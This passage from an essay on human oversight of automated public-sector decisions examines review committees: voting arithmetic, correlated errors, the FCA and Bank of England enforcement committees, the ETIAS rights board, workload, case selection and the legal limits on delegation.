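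*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the program but reluctant to correct it, and that some worked around it instead. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on their oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Automation bias in the psychological sense may have been only a small part of the problem.

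Counsellors used the workarounds during the interview. They had to choose among 22 answers to a question about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and neither homelessness nor a criminal record was on the list. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Another workaround was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These judgements had serious consequences, but none of them showed up as overrides.

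The low override rate does not prove that the program was accurate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska observe in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access to algorithms often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the statistical models were applied correctly.

A committee with its own time and no local manager to please would probably have overridden more automated decisions, though an authority could give individual reviewers the same time and independence. But a committee that worked from the electronic record would have read "too much competition" and had no reason to suspect that the person was homeless.

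### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones. These invented figures illustrate how much a committee's results depend on its voting rule. The last column applies these rates to 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong.

| Rule for stopping a decision | Wrong decisions caught | Sound decisions wrongly stopped | Out of 10,000 |
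|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 300 caught, 950 wrongly stopped |
| Either of two can block | 84% | 19% | 420 caught, 1,805 wrongly stopped |
| Both of two must object | 36% | 1% | 180 caught, 95 wrongly stopped |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 324 caught, 266 wrongly stopped |

The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that whether one notices an error doesn't change the chance that another does. If either of two reviewers can block a decision, they catch 84% of wrong decisions, because both miss the error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They also wrongly block 19% of sound decisions, because both pass a sound decision 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A committee of three that decides by majority catches 64.8% of wrong decisions, because all three notice the error 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time and exactly two notice it 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time.

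The second reviewer thus catches many more errors but also raises many more false alarms. The AI Act's two-person check on face matches works this way, because either person can stop a match by declining to confirm it. A majority of three catches only 24 more wrong decisions than one reviewer, but it wrongly stops 684 fewer sound ones. An authority that sets up a three-member panel mainly to catch more errors may gain less than it expects.

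Laux objects that two members are too few to pool judgements, and the table supports this. Two people who disagree have no majority, so the authority must decide in advance whether one objection is enough. Either choice reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a majority vote among three members can reduce both.

A committee that decides by majority catches more errors than one reviewer only if each member catches more than half of them. If each member catches a share *d* of wrong decisions, a majority of three catches 3*d*² − 2*d*³, which is less than *d* when *d* is below one half. For example, if each catches 40%, the majority catches 35.2%. Adding members amplifies the effect in either direction. A majority of five catches 68.3% if each member catches 60%, and 31.7% if each catches 40%. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and people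 who cite it in favour of committees tend to forget that it also shows when committees do worse than one reviewer.

Real reviewers may well catch fewer than half of errors. If just 2% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58% of them caught at most 29% of the errors. A majority vote of three such counsellors would catch about 20%.

Weak reviewers catch more errors together when any one of them can block a decision. Three who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 78.4%, though at a 10% false alarm rate each they would also stop 27.1% of sound decisions. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to a stopped decision. If a benefit refusal goes back for another look, a false alarm takes some staff time and perhaps adds a few weeks of delay, while a missed error can leave a household without money. One objection should probably be enough in such cases, but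 it would be a bad rule for stopping payments that people are waiting for.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption in the table, because committee members have much in common. If all three learned in the same training course that a score above 80 indicates fraud, they will all misread one that means something else. If the file omits the widow's pension, none of them will see it. And if the screen shows each of them the same recommendation to refuse, it biases them all toward refusing, as the wrong suggestions biased the radiologists.

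Suppose, as an extreme case, that 60% of wrong decisions contain an obvious mistake that every reviewer notices, and the other 40% depend on a fact missing from the file. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, and so does a panel of three or thirty, whether it decides by majority or lets any member block a decision. Adding members raises the cost without catching more errors.

A milder version is more realistic and almost as bad. In it, half the wrong decisions are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer catches 30%, so the average is still 60%. A majority of three catches 97.2% of the easy errors but only 21.6% of the hard ones, or 59.4% overall, which is marginally worse than one reviewer. If either of two reviewers can block a decision, the pair catches 75% of errors, compared with 84% if the reviewers' misses were independent.

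Few experiments have studied groups supervising automated systems, and none appears to have compared a standing committee with a single reviewer on real administrative decisions. The closest test is a 2000 aviation study in which Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Flying a plane differs from deciding benefit claims, and crew members have other work to do besides checking. Still, one would expect this result if both people were relying on the same aid.

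An authority can reduce the overlap between members, for example by giving one member the original documents but not the computer's recommendation. This is likely to help more than adding a fourth or fifth person who sees the same screen.

### What happens when reviewers talk and share the work

The figures so far are for committees whose members vote without discussing the case. Discussion can raise the detection rate. If one member spots that the program misread a date of birth, she can point to the document and the others will agree. When every error is that easy to demonstrate, a panel of three needs only one member to notice it, and the panel's detection rate approaches 93.6%. But many errors in high-risk decisions involve matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant's account of an illness is credible, and a member who alone doubts the decision may be outvoted.

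Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. Members hear mostly arguments for that side and find that the others agree, so they finish more confident than they began. Three officials who each think the software is usually right could leave the meeting convinced that it is nearly always right, while a committee of sceptics could become too ready to stop sound decisions.

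The other danger is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because someone else is also responsible. Green reports that automation by itself can weaken people's sense of control and responsibility, and a committee could add to this. Suppose two reviewers who would each catch 60% of errors alone each catch only 40% because they trust the other to be careful. If either can block a decision, together they catch 64%, slightly more than one careful reviewer, for twice the work. If three reviewers relax in the same way and decide by majority, they catch the 35.2% calculated above.

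The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how well a committee performs, and an authority should be suspicious of a panel whose members always agree. This does not mean that a committee is generally worse than one reviewer.

### Faults that repeat

A committee that examines the system as well as single cases does not have to catch every instance of a repeated fault, because finding one can lead to a repair.

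Suppose a fault is so subtle that a reviewer notices it in only 30% of affected cases. If a committee has the same chance of noticing it in each case, independently of the others, and reads ten affected cases, the probability that it notices the fault at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. By this calculation, a single reviewer who read the same ten cases would do as well. But if ten caseworkers each read one case, three of them might have a vague suspicion and nobody to compare it with. The advantage comes from reviewing the cases together and having a mandate to ask why the same fault keeps recurring.

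This fits what happened in Poland, where hundreds of offices mostly accepted the scheme's results for four years. The audit office looked at the whole scheme and found that the scoring rules treated women and men differently, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. A counsellor could hardly have seen that from one five-minute interview. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court on the more formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool used. The court agreed in 2018, and the government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

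Even a system-wide review cannot find a fault that leaves no trace in the material it examines. If ten job seekers' records all list "too much competition", reviewers cannot tell from the records alone whether all ten people actually faced it. Someone would have to speak to the job seekers to find out.

### What review offers besides accuracy

A defender of human review can accept most of this and reply that review has purposes besides accuracy. People also want someone to hear them, explain why the authority refused, and answer for the result. Research that Green cites suggests that people find algorithmic decisions less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and find it dehumanising when a computer evaluates them. These are good reasons to involve humans, but a committee can meet some of these needs better than others.

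A committee can help most with explanation. It can demand the program's rules, question the people who wrote them and tell the claimant in ordinary language what happened. This is useful even when the committee has failed to see that the decision is wrong. If it had told the Spanish widow which condition the program had recorded as unmet, she could have supplied the document that proved otherwise. She knew things that were not in the file, so she would not have shared the reviewers' blind spots. But the explanation must be true as well as clear, since the clinicians followed bad advice because it came with a simple explanation.

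Dignity is harder to separate from accuracy. A hearing before people who listen and can change the result treats the claimant with respect, even if they uphold the refusal. But a committee can hear only a small share of cases, and one that decides on paper may seem no more human to the claimant than the software did. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the arrangement of decision-makers affects whether people see the process as fair. However, a sympathetic panel could seem fair and still miss most errors, which would be the false reassurance Green describes. Koulu observes that human oversight attracts lawmakers partly because it is easy to implement and observe.

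A committee can also improve accountability without catching more errors in individual files. It can record who chose the system, what error rate they accepted and which warnings they ignored. But it can weaken accountability if leaders answer every complaint by saying that the committee approved. The expert group that advised Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in 2020 had no power to change how its grading algorithm was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An advisory group without that power can still be cited in support of a decision it did not control.

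Before the software goes live, Green would require the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and then obtain approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. An expert committee attached to the authority could scrutinise that evidence, but it could not supply the democratic approval. The committee would also have to meet the same standard, so the authority should test the committee and a single reviewer on the same cases, with known answers, before relying on either.

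## How a review committee is composed and run

How much a review committee adds depends on who its members are, what they can see and whom they need to please. Three reviewers who share an employer, a training course and a screen may add little to one careful reviewer. Laux proposes six principles for deciding these things, based on the idea from democratic theory that people can reasonably trust institutions whose rules assume that officials will sometimes fail. For example, a defendant can trust twelve jurors more than one partly because twelve are harder to bribe.

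Laux thinks human overseers of AI fail because they lack the competence to notice a mistake or have reasons not to look for one, such as boredom, lack of time or a wish to please whoever pays them. Each of his principles affects particular choices in setting up a committee.

| Principle | Meaning for a committee | Choices it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The authority must show that the members can do the job | Expertise, appointment |
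| Periodical mandates | Members serve limited terms | Length of term, renewal, removal |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide each case | Quorum, voting, dissents |
| Limited competence | No single body holds too much power | Remit, staff, budget, access to records |
| Justiciability and accountability | Others can challenge the committee and its members | Appeals, conflicts of interest |
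| Transparency | The public can see how the review works | Reasons, statistics, publication |

("Competence" in the fourth row means legal power, not skill.) Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives. He is less sure that they make overseers more skilled, and thinks limited terms could make them less so. His argument is theoretical, so the best evidence on how such rules work comes from committees that already use them, although none of these reviews software.

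### A separate committee inside a regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, has a Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC) that takes contested enforcement decisions on its behalf. The RDC hears cases against firms and individuals whom FCA staff accuse of misconduct, and does not review algorithms. But its members must judge the work of people inside the same organisation, as a ministry's benefits panel would.

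Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigate a case and recommend a sanction. A panel of the Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC), which generally includes the chair or a deputy and at least two other members, decides whether to send the accused a warning notice. The accused then has at least 14 days to reply and can ask to address the panel in person. Afterwards the panel decides whether to issue a decision notice. *DEPP 3 The nature and procedure of the RDC* bars the panel from discussing the case with the staff responsible for it after the warning notice, unless the accused is present or can respond. The committee has its own lawyers and support staff, and only its chair is an FCA employee.

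In Laux's terms this is first-degree oversight, because there is no sanction until the committee decides. The FCA's *Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC)* describes the committee as the final stage of the FCA's own decision-making, not an appeal body. A panel reviewing automated refusals would usually act after the decision had been made, but could copy the separation.

That separation has limits. The FCA Board appoints the RDC's members, and staff can drop a case without the RDC's agreement. The RDC must also accept any formal agreement in which staff and the accused have settled some of the issues. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes the RDC as not wholly independent, but says its structural separation gives firms some assurance.

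The RDC's remit is also narrower than it used to be. In November 2021 the FCA moved several types of decision from the RDC to its own senior managers. FIN's *FCA confirms changes to decision-making process* (2021) lists them as the authorisation of firms and approval of individuals, straightforward contested cancellations of a firm's permissions, limits on those permissions, and the start of civil or criminal proceedings. Many people who responded to the consultation saw the RDC as essential to fair procedure, but the FCA went ahead without changes. In its notice of the reform, the FCA said it wanted to respond more quickly to consumer harm. The RDC kept cases in which the FCA proposes a disciplinary sanction or a prohibition order. The FCA's *Changes to our penalty and decision-making policies* (2026), a consultation that closed in August 2026, proposed more flexibility over who approves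 settlements but listed no changes to the RDC's remit.

The 2021 reform removed licensing decisions from the committee. These decisions are numerous and often routine, so they are probably among the first that a regulator would automate. A similar committee for an automated system would face the same risk if the regulator set the committee's remit in its own handbook, because the regulator could then shrink that remit when the committee slowed it down. Putting the remit in legislation would make this harder.

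Evidence that the committee changes outcomes is encouraging but imprecise. The FCA says panels have altered decisions in many cases after hearing from the firm or individual, and have sometimes dropped the action. In its review at the end of the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*, the RDC reports that it imposed different sanctions from those that staff had recommended "in some matters". It gives no count, which would be one of the more useful figures for judging its independence.

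### Who appoints the members, and for what expertise

The head of the department that runs the software has an obvious reason to prefer agreeable reviewers when making appointments. The Bank of England avoids this problem in its Enforcement Decision Making Committee (EDMC), a sister body to the RDC created in 2018. Under the procedures in the Bank's *Enforcement Decision Making Committee* (2024), its board of directors appoints the members after an open competition. Members may not be Bank employees or sit on any other Bank committee.

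Letting outside bodies choose the members is an even stronger safeguard. Each of the five seats on the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board belongs to a particular office or institution, so the authority that runs the screening cannot fill the board with allies. But a data protection office will usually send a data protection lawyer, even if the board already has enough of them. A benefits authority could combine the two methods by letting, say, the ombudsman and a claimants' organisation each fill one seat, then recruiting the other members by competition for the skills still missing.

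The skills a committee needs depend on its task. Laux notes that a doctor who works with a medical AI needs to know medicine, whereas someone auditing the same system for bias may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. The RDC draws its members from business, consumer and financial services backgrounds. The two members it gained in April 2026 bring legal, financial services and enforcement experience, according to Mondo Visione's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Board Appoints 2 New Members* (2026). These backgrounds suit misconduct cases, but a committee for BOSCO would need someone who knows the rules on the electricity discount, someone who can test a program, and ideally someone who has decided such claims by hand.

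The principle of justification requires more than a good CV. Green wants experimental evidence that people can oversee a particular system, and Laux largely agrees. An authority could apply this to recruitment by giving candidates old files with known errors and seeing which errors they find. Laux cautions that a test score can make judgements about values look more certain than they are. People can agree fairly easily on whether a candidate missed a wrong date of birth, but much less easily on whether a rule treats single mothers fairly.

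Conflicts of interest make expertise harder to find. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires that most members of a committee overseeing its cases not be practising accountants, auditors or actuaries, and nobody may join within five years of carrying out statutory audits. A similar rule for a benefits program would stop anyone who had worked on it or for its supplier in the past five years from reviewing its decisions, including some of the people who understand it best. A reasonable compromise is to bar them from membership but let the committee question them as witnesses.

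Some conflicts arise only in a particular case. RDC members must disclose them, and the person who receives the disclosure can make the member stand down. Bank members declare their interests before appointment, at regular intervals and again before each case. These rules deal well with a member who owns shares in the accused bank, but less well with a reviewer who recommended the software three years ago and would be embarrassed to find it faulty. A committee that reviews automated decisions should therefore treat having recommended the software as a conflict too.

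### Terms, renewal and removal

Limited terms are meant to prevent capture. Laux gives the example of an outside auditor who is lenient with an AI developer in the hope of another contract. The same can happen on a committee if members depend on the authority for reappointment.

Committees with limited terms also lose expertise when members leave. According to the Bank of England's *Enforcement Decision Making Committee Report 2025/26* (2026), five of the committee's eight members, including the chair and deputy chair, were due to finish their terms in July 2026. All five had served since the committee began. The Bank had foreseen this and recruited three members in 2024 so that some experience would remain. It also lengthened terms from three years to five, renewable once.

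Turnover also costs money. The Bank attributes £94,956 of spending to the committee for the year to February 2026. Members received £45,903 of this for cases and general work, and nearly all of the other £49,053 went on recruiting new members, though a year of such heavy recruitment is not typical.

Rules on removal protect members who give unwelcome answers. The FCA Board can remove an RDC member only for misconduct or incapacity, and the Bank's directors can remove a member only if they are satisfied that the member is unable or unfit to serve. Neither rule lets an official remove a reviewer for overrides the official dislikes. But an authority can still decline to renew a member's appointment, so the protection weakens as a renewable term nears its end.

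A single, longer term with staggered starting dates would avoid most of these problems. If six members each served six years and one left every year, the other five would always have at least a year's experience, and nobody would be seeking reappointment. The authority couldn't reappoint good members, but it could still ask them to train their successors.

### Quorum, votes and dissents

Both financial committees normally decide by vote in panels of three, and the panel's chair has a casting vote in a tie. A casting vote matters only when an even number of members sit, so an authority that keeps an odd number on each panel can mostly do without one. The Bank requires at least three members throughout a case, so if illness reduces a panel to two, the Bank must appoint a new member.

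The panel that considers the accused's reply is usually the one that approved the warning notice. This saves a second set of members from reading a long file, but the accused must then persuade members to change their own minds. This is less of a concern when a committee first reviews an automated decision, because its members did not make it. If a claim returned to the committee after remittal, though, a new panel would be safer.

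Laux says collective decisions need carefully designed voting rules. The handling of dissent matters because one member's doubt can be valuable even when the majority is right to uphold the decision on the evidence in the file. In the previous section's arithmetic, each reviewer catches a hard error 30% of the time. A majority of three usually misses these errors, but exactly one member objects in 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 44.1% of such cases. If the secretary recorded why that member objected, and the same reason appeared in ten files over three months, the committee would have good grounds to examine the program.

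The RDC meets in private, and its rules do not provide for published dissents. Publishing dissents by name could expose members to pressure and make a refusal harder for the authority to defend. A committee can get most of the benefit of publication by keeping an internal record of dissents, with a yearly summary of recurring doubts.

### Staff, budget and access to the system

Laux's principle of limited competence reflects the suspicion that institutions expand and monopolise decisions. It suggests giving a review committee power over results but not over the software's design, since members would otherwise have to judge complaints about rules they had designed. Laux also imagines several oversight bodies of similar technical ability checking each other, perhaps in competition. This is in tension with his worry about auditors, because reviewers who compete for an authority's business have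 a reason to please it.

A committee with limited powers still needs its own staff. The secretariat decides which papers reach the members and drafts much of what they sign, and the authority could influence both if it supplied the staff. The RDC has permanent staff and lawyers separate from the investigators. The Bank has a lighter arrangement, giving its committee a support team for each case and a lawyer from the Bank's legal department who has not worked on the matter. The committee's outgoing chair says the Bank rigorously respected the committee's independence, so the lighter arrangement can work. A benefits committee with thousands of cases would probably still need permanent staff.

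A fixed budget can also weaken a committee, even if its members stay the same. If the number of contested decisions doubled, the committee would have less time for each file. An authority could prevent this by setting the budget per case received.

The financial committees are a poor model for access to information. The RDC can ask FCA staff to explain a recommendation or investigate further, but has no statutory power to make anyone attend or provide information. Members of the Bank's committee see confidential material only in connection with the matters before them. This restriction makes sense for enforcement, where unrelated information about a bank might prejudice a case. But a review committee under the same rule could read one person's file but couldn't check whether the program had refused many others for the same reason.

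For automated decisions, the committee should have standing access to the logs, the rules or code, and a test copy of the program. It could then change one entry in a refused application and see whether the program still refused it. The logs would need to record which version of the program ran, what data it used, its output, and what the official did next. If a private supplier owns the code, the authority must secure this access in the purchase contract, because the committee would have little bargaining power if it found the access missing during a case. In return, members would have to keep the material strictly confidential.

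### Publication and delay

A firm or individual that loses before either financial committee can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, part of the court system, which considers it afresh. In 2025/26 the tribunal issued six substantive decisions on cases that the RDC had decided. It agreed each time that regulatory action was justified, but changed some of the penalties. These results reflect reasonably well on the RDC, but they don't cover the cases that nobody took further.

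Laux wants overseers to publish how they work, how well they performed when tested and whether they use AI themselves, in terms lay people can follow. The Bank's committee must report each year on its meetings, costs, conflicts of interest, successful challenges and the number of matters it received. Yet for 2025/26 the committee stated that it met 16 times but described its workload only as "multiple cases". With so few cases, exact figures might identify someone. A benefits committee with thousands of files would not have that reason to withhold them.

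A review committee could publish the reasons for its decisions, with names removed, and statistics on how often it changed a result. But if it revealed exactly which pattern of transactions triggers a fraud check, some people would learn to avoid that pattern. The committee can usually tell a claimant which fact led to a refusal without publishing the threshold.

Careful procedure also takes time. The RDC completed 17 cases in 2025/26, eight of them before a panel, and made 34 decisions. The panel cases took 10.1 months on average. Two very complex cases raised that average, but most of the others still took six to eight months. A benefit refusal is a much smaller matter than the failure of an investment fund, and a panel could settle most refusals in an afternoon. But a household without money cannot wait for two rounds of notices and replies, which would also tend to overrun the GDPR's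 one-month deadline.

### ETIAS

The EU's planned travel authorisation system will include both human reviewers and expert boards, but the experts will have no power over the result. Travellers from more than 60 visa-free countries will complete an online application. Software will compare it with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, and check the answers to questions about matters such as past convictions. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically.

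*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires staff at the ETIAS National Unit of the responsible country to manually process every application with a confirmed database match, called a hit. They must refuse the application for two types of hit, for example when the EU's police database lists the applicant's passport as stolen. For other hits, they assess the risk and decide for themselves.

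The regulation is strictest about the risk indicators. A National Unit may never decide automatically on the basis of a hit against them, and must assess the risk individually in every case. The system records when each step took place, which data it used and who made the assessment, and the assessor must add the justification for the result. A review committee would want this kind of record, but it cannot show whether the official considered the traveller's circumstances or only found a justification for agreeing with the hit.

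The European Commission specifies the risks on which the indicators are based, such as irregular migration from a particular group of travellers, and reviews them at least every six months. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, turns these risks into indicators. Under the regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, the unit may combine data such as age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, and level of education. A Screening Board with members from the National Units, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol advises on this work.

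The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board mainly advises the Screening Board, which in turn only advises the people who set the indicators. Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* lists the guidance board's members as Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer and representatives of Frontex's Consultative Forum, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency. Each can have two alternates. The members elect their own chair for two years, and in November 2024 they chose an adviser from Germany's data protection authority.

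Frontex has closer ties to the board than the list might suggest. Its Fundamental Rights Office hosts the secretariat, according to *3.2. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, and supplied the deputy chair. The Consultative Forum's representative works for the Council of Europe, so that seat's independence from Frontex is less of a concern. Compared with the RDC, the board has more independent members but a less independent secretariat.

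### What the Guidance Board has advised

The board's first guidance note appears in Frontex's public register as *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. The civil liberties group Statewatch describes its argument in *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026). The note treats nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited indicators because they can act as proxies for race, colour or ethnic origin. It gives the example of Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American. An indicator that singled out the city could expose a traveller from there to racial bias even if the system held no information about race.

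Suppose the Central Unit wrote an indicator for people aged 18 to 30 who live in Detroit and have only secondary education. If the applicants it matched resembled the city's population, about four in five would be Black. An official in a National Unit who received one such application would see only an age, a city and a level of education. Somebody would notice the disproportion only by looking at the indicator and its results together, which is the best argument for having the board.

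The note's advice is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which lists nationality and residence among the data that indicators may combine. It may be meant as a warning against using them in ways that single out an ethnic group, not as a complete ban. The Central Unit has to decide which uses are acceptable, and the board cannot make it choose the stricter reading.

In November 2025 the board published guidance on the right to an effective judicial remedy. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, reports that the guidance covers clear reasons for refusals, access to files, and openness when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. This could help individual travellers even though the board never sees their cases, because a traveller who learns that an indicator contributed to the refusal has something specific to challenge.

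There is little evidence of the board's influence. *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available* (Riehle, 2024) summarises the board's annual report on 2023 as an account of meetings, consultations and preparations for the launch, including work on the screening rules and watchlist. It mentions no indicator that was changed or dropped on the board's advice. That report covers an early period, and the board's later work sounds more substantive. According to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, in June 2025 the members discussed their 2024 annual report and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. FRA also notes that they discussed the 2025 report the following April. But a list of discussions cannot establish influence. To show it, the board would have to publish each recommendation alongside what the Central Unit did about it.

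None of this has been tested in live operation. In July 2026 the EU moved the ETIAS launch to 2027 (Price, 2026, *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*). A month later it postponed the launch indefinitely because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, a separate database of border crossings (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). The board's chair, elected in 2024, could complete a full two-year term before the system handles a real application.

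The delay gives the EU time to resolve some legal problems. Statewatch reports that Frontex blamed persistent legal uncertainty on the Commission's failure to issue guidance that was due in 2024. The EU's Court of Justice has also yet to decide a Belgian case about whether the permitted purposes for using ETIAS data are specific enough. No one will know until the system starts how often National Units will depart from a hit, or whether the board will notice if they almost never do.

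### How much work a committee can do

A benefits office would have far more cases to review than the RDC, which makes 34 decisions a year. If an authority makes 200,000 automated decisions a year and people contest 2% of them, it has 4,000 cases to review. If three members each spend 40 minutes on a case, each case takes two hours of their combined time. Reviewing all 4,000 would take 8,000 hours, or five full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year each. Reviewing all 200,000 decisions this way would take 400,000 hours, or 250 posts.

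These invented figures cover only the members' time. Hearings, written reasons and support staff would add to the cost. The estimate also depends heavily on the contest rate, which the authority cannot control. If a faulty update raised it from 2% to 4%, the committee's work would become more important and it would suddenly need ten posts.

A committee can save time by having one member read each case first. The RDC similarly lets its chair or a deputy decide straightforward cases alone, after considering how significant, novel, complex and disputed they are. If one member read all 4,000 cases and passed a quarter to two colleagues, the work would fall to 4,000 hours, or two and a half posts. But the other 3,000 claimants would each depend on one reader. It would be safer to let that reader grant a claim alone but require a full panel to uphold a refusal. The saving would then depend on how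 many refusals were plainly wrong.

### Which decisions to review

Even a well-staffed committee sees only a small share of decisions, so what it finds depends heavily on how they are chosen. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 decisions (5%) are wrong, and the committee can read 4,000 files. The shares of wrong decisions below are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Method of selection | Share of selected decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions among 4,000 files | What it tends to miss |
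|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 30% | 1,200 | Mistakes that nobody contests |
| Risk | 15% | 600 | Mistakes that look routine |
| Random sample | 5% | 200 | Rare mistakes |

Appeals are the most productive source in this example because the claimant often has information that the program lacks. They also help people who have asked for it, and where the law gives people a right to human review, the authority cannot turn them away to review a more systematic sample instead. But 8,800 of the 10,000 mistakes never reach the committee. Wrongly approved claims rarely reach it either, since few people appeal against a decision to pay them.

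Selection by risk can reach people who do not complain. The authority might pick decisions that stop a household's only income, or that fall just short of a threshold. ETIAS selects cases for its National Units this way. Staff there see only applications with hits, so a traveller whom the software wrongly clears gets no human review. Selection by risk works badly if the authority relies on the program's own confidence score, because a program that has misread a form may still give its result the maximum score.

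Reviewers find the fewest mistakes per file in a random sample, but it is the only one of the three that can be used to estimate the overall error rate. A sample of 400 files would measure a true error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points if reviewers judged every file correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes. The single reviewer in the previous section catches 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. That reviewer would report that 12.5% of decisions were wrong (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10%), two and a half times the true rate. A majority of three such reviewers would report about 5.9% if their mistakes were independent. This is a good reason to use a full panel on the sample, even if a single member screens the appeals.

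Random sampling often misses rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 400 files has about a 98% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 0.1%, the chance falls to 33%, even though the fault would harm 200 people a year. Complaints and targeted searches are more likely to reveal such a fault.

Most authorities should therefore combine the methods, as Finnish Customs does with random and risk-based selection. The committee in this example could hear all 4,000 appeals and also review a random sample of 400 files, which would take another 800 hours, or half a full-time post. When several cases pointed to the same fault, the committee could search the logs for similar cases instead of waiting for more people to complain.

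### Keeping the skill to judge

A committee's first members will probably have decided claims by hand before the software arrived, but their successors may not have. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gave them this practice. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually lose the feel for what a contract has left out.

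This is plausible, but the essay's evidence is indirect. It cites flight simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time even though the information to catch the problem was available. Those studies show over-reliance on automation, which can affect people whose skills are intact. The essay also acknowledges that Anthropic, the AI company whose data it uses to show which jobs are most exposed, declines to predict widespread loss of skill.

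Regulators have reason to watch for loss of skill among their staff. In 2026 the FCA reported that AI automation had cut the time for handling simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes on average, which let supervisors concentrate on more important work. The FCA reports no loss of skill. But new staff often learn what an ordinary file looks like from simple cases, and someone who has seen few ordinary files will find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

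Fixed terms make the problem worse over time. A committee that replaces all its members within ten years could lose everyone who remembers manual work and then recruit from a department where nobody has done any. The conflict Laux describes between rotation and competence then goes beyond how quickly new members learn, because there may be nobody left to teach them.

The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. The committee in the example above has the equivalent of five full-time members. If each decided 40 claims a year without the system, at two hours per claim, the practice would take 400 hours in total, or a quarter of one full-time post. Members would need to compare their answers with each other's and with what later proved correct, because practice without feedback can make bad habits permanent.

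The authority must choose whether committee members decide live claims or closed ones. Live claims are more realistic, but a member who decides one cannot fairly review it later, and a committee that regularly does the department's work becomes less independent of the department. Closed files with the computer's recommendation removed avoid both problems. But they contain only what somebody wrote down, which in the Polish job centres left out a good deal, so members should also sit in on some interviews.

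## How such a body fits with existing regulators, ombudsmen and courts

A committee with good members and full access to the program may still lack the legal power to change a refusal. Legislation gives a regulator its powers and usually specifies who may use them. Several other bodies may also already have a role in the same decision.

### Why a regulator cannot simply bind itself

Suppose a statute gives "the Director" the power to decide benefit claims. The Director sets up an expert committee and promises to follow its rulings. A claimant who loses before the committee can argue that the refusal is unlawful, because the Director never decided the claim.

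A similar argument succeeded in England in 1970. A company called Lavender wanted to dig gravel from farmland, and the housing minister had the power to decide its planning appeal. His policy was to refuse such appeals whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because this policy had in effect handed the decision to the agriculture minister, who had no power to make it. The housing minister could have given his colleague's objection a lot of weight as long as he made up his own mind, and the same applies to a Director who listens to a committee.

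The Director might try to delegate the power formally. Courts generally presume that whoever receives a power from the legislature must use it personally, but legislation can provide otherwise. In Britain, a ministry's own staff can normally decide in the minister's name, but this does not extend to outside experts. The FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee can take real decisions because legislation lets the FCA delegate to committees. Finland's constitution is stricter and lets only public authorities exercise significant public power, so an ordinary Act of parliament could not let a private panel decide benefit refusals.

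Software raises the same problem, because a computer is not the person named in the law either. In Australia, a system that makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025). The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 pieces of primary legislation that give such authority, each in its own way. The social security provision, which dates from 2001, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own.

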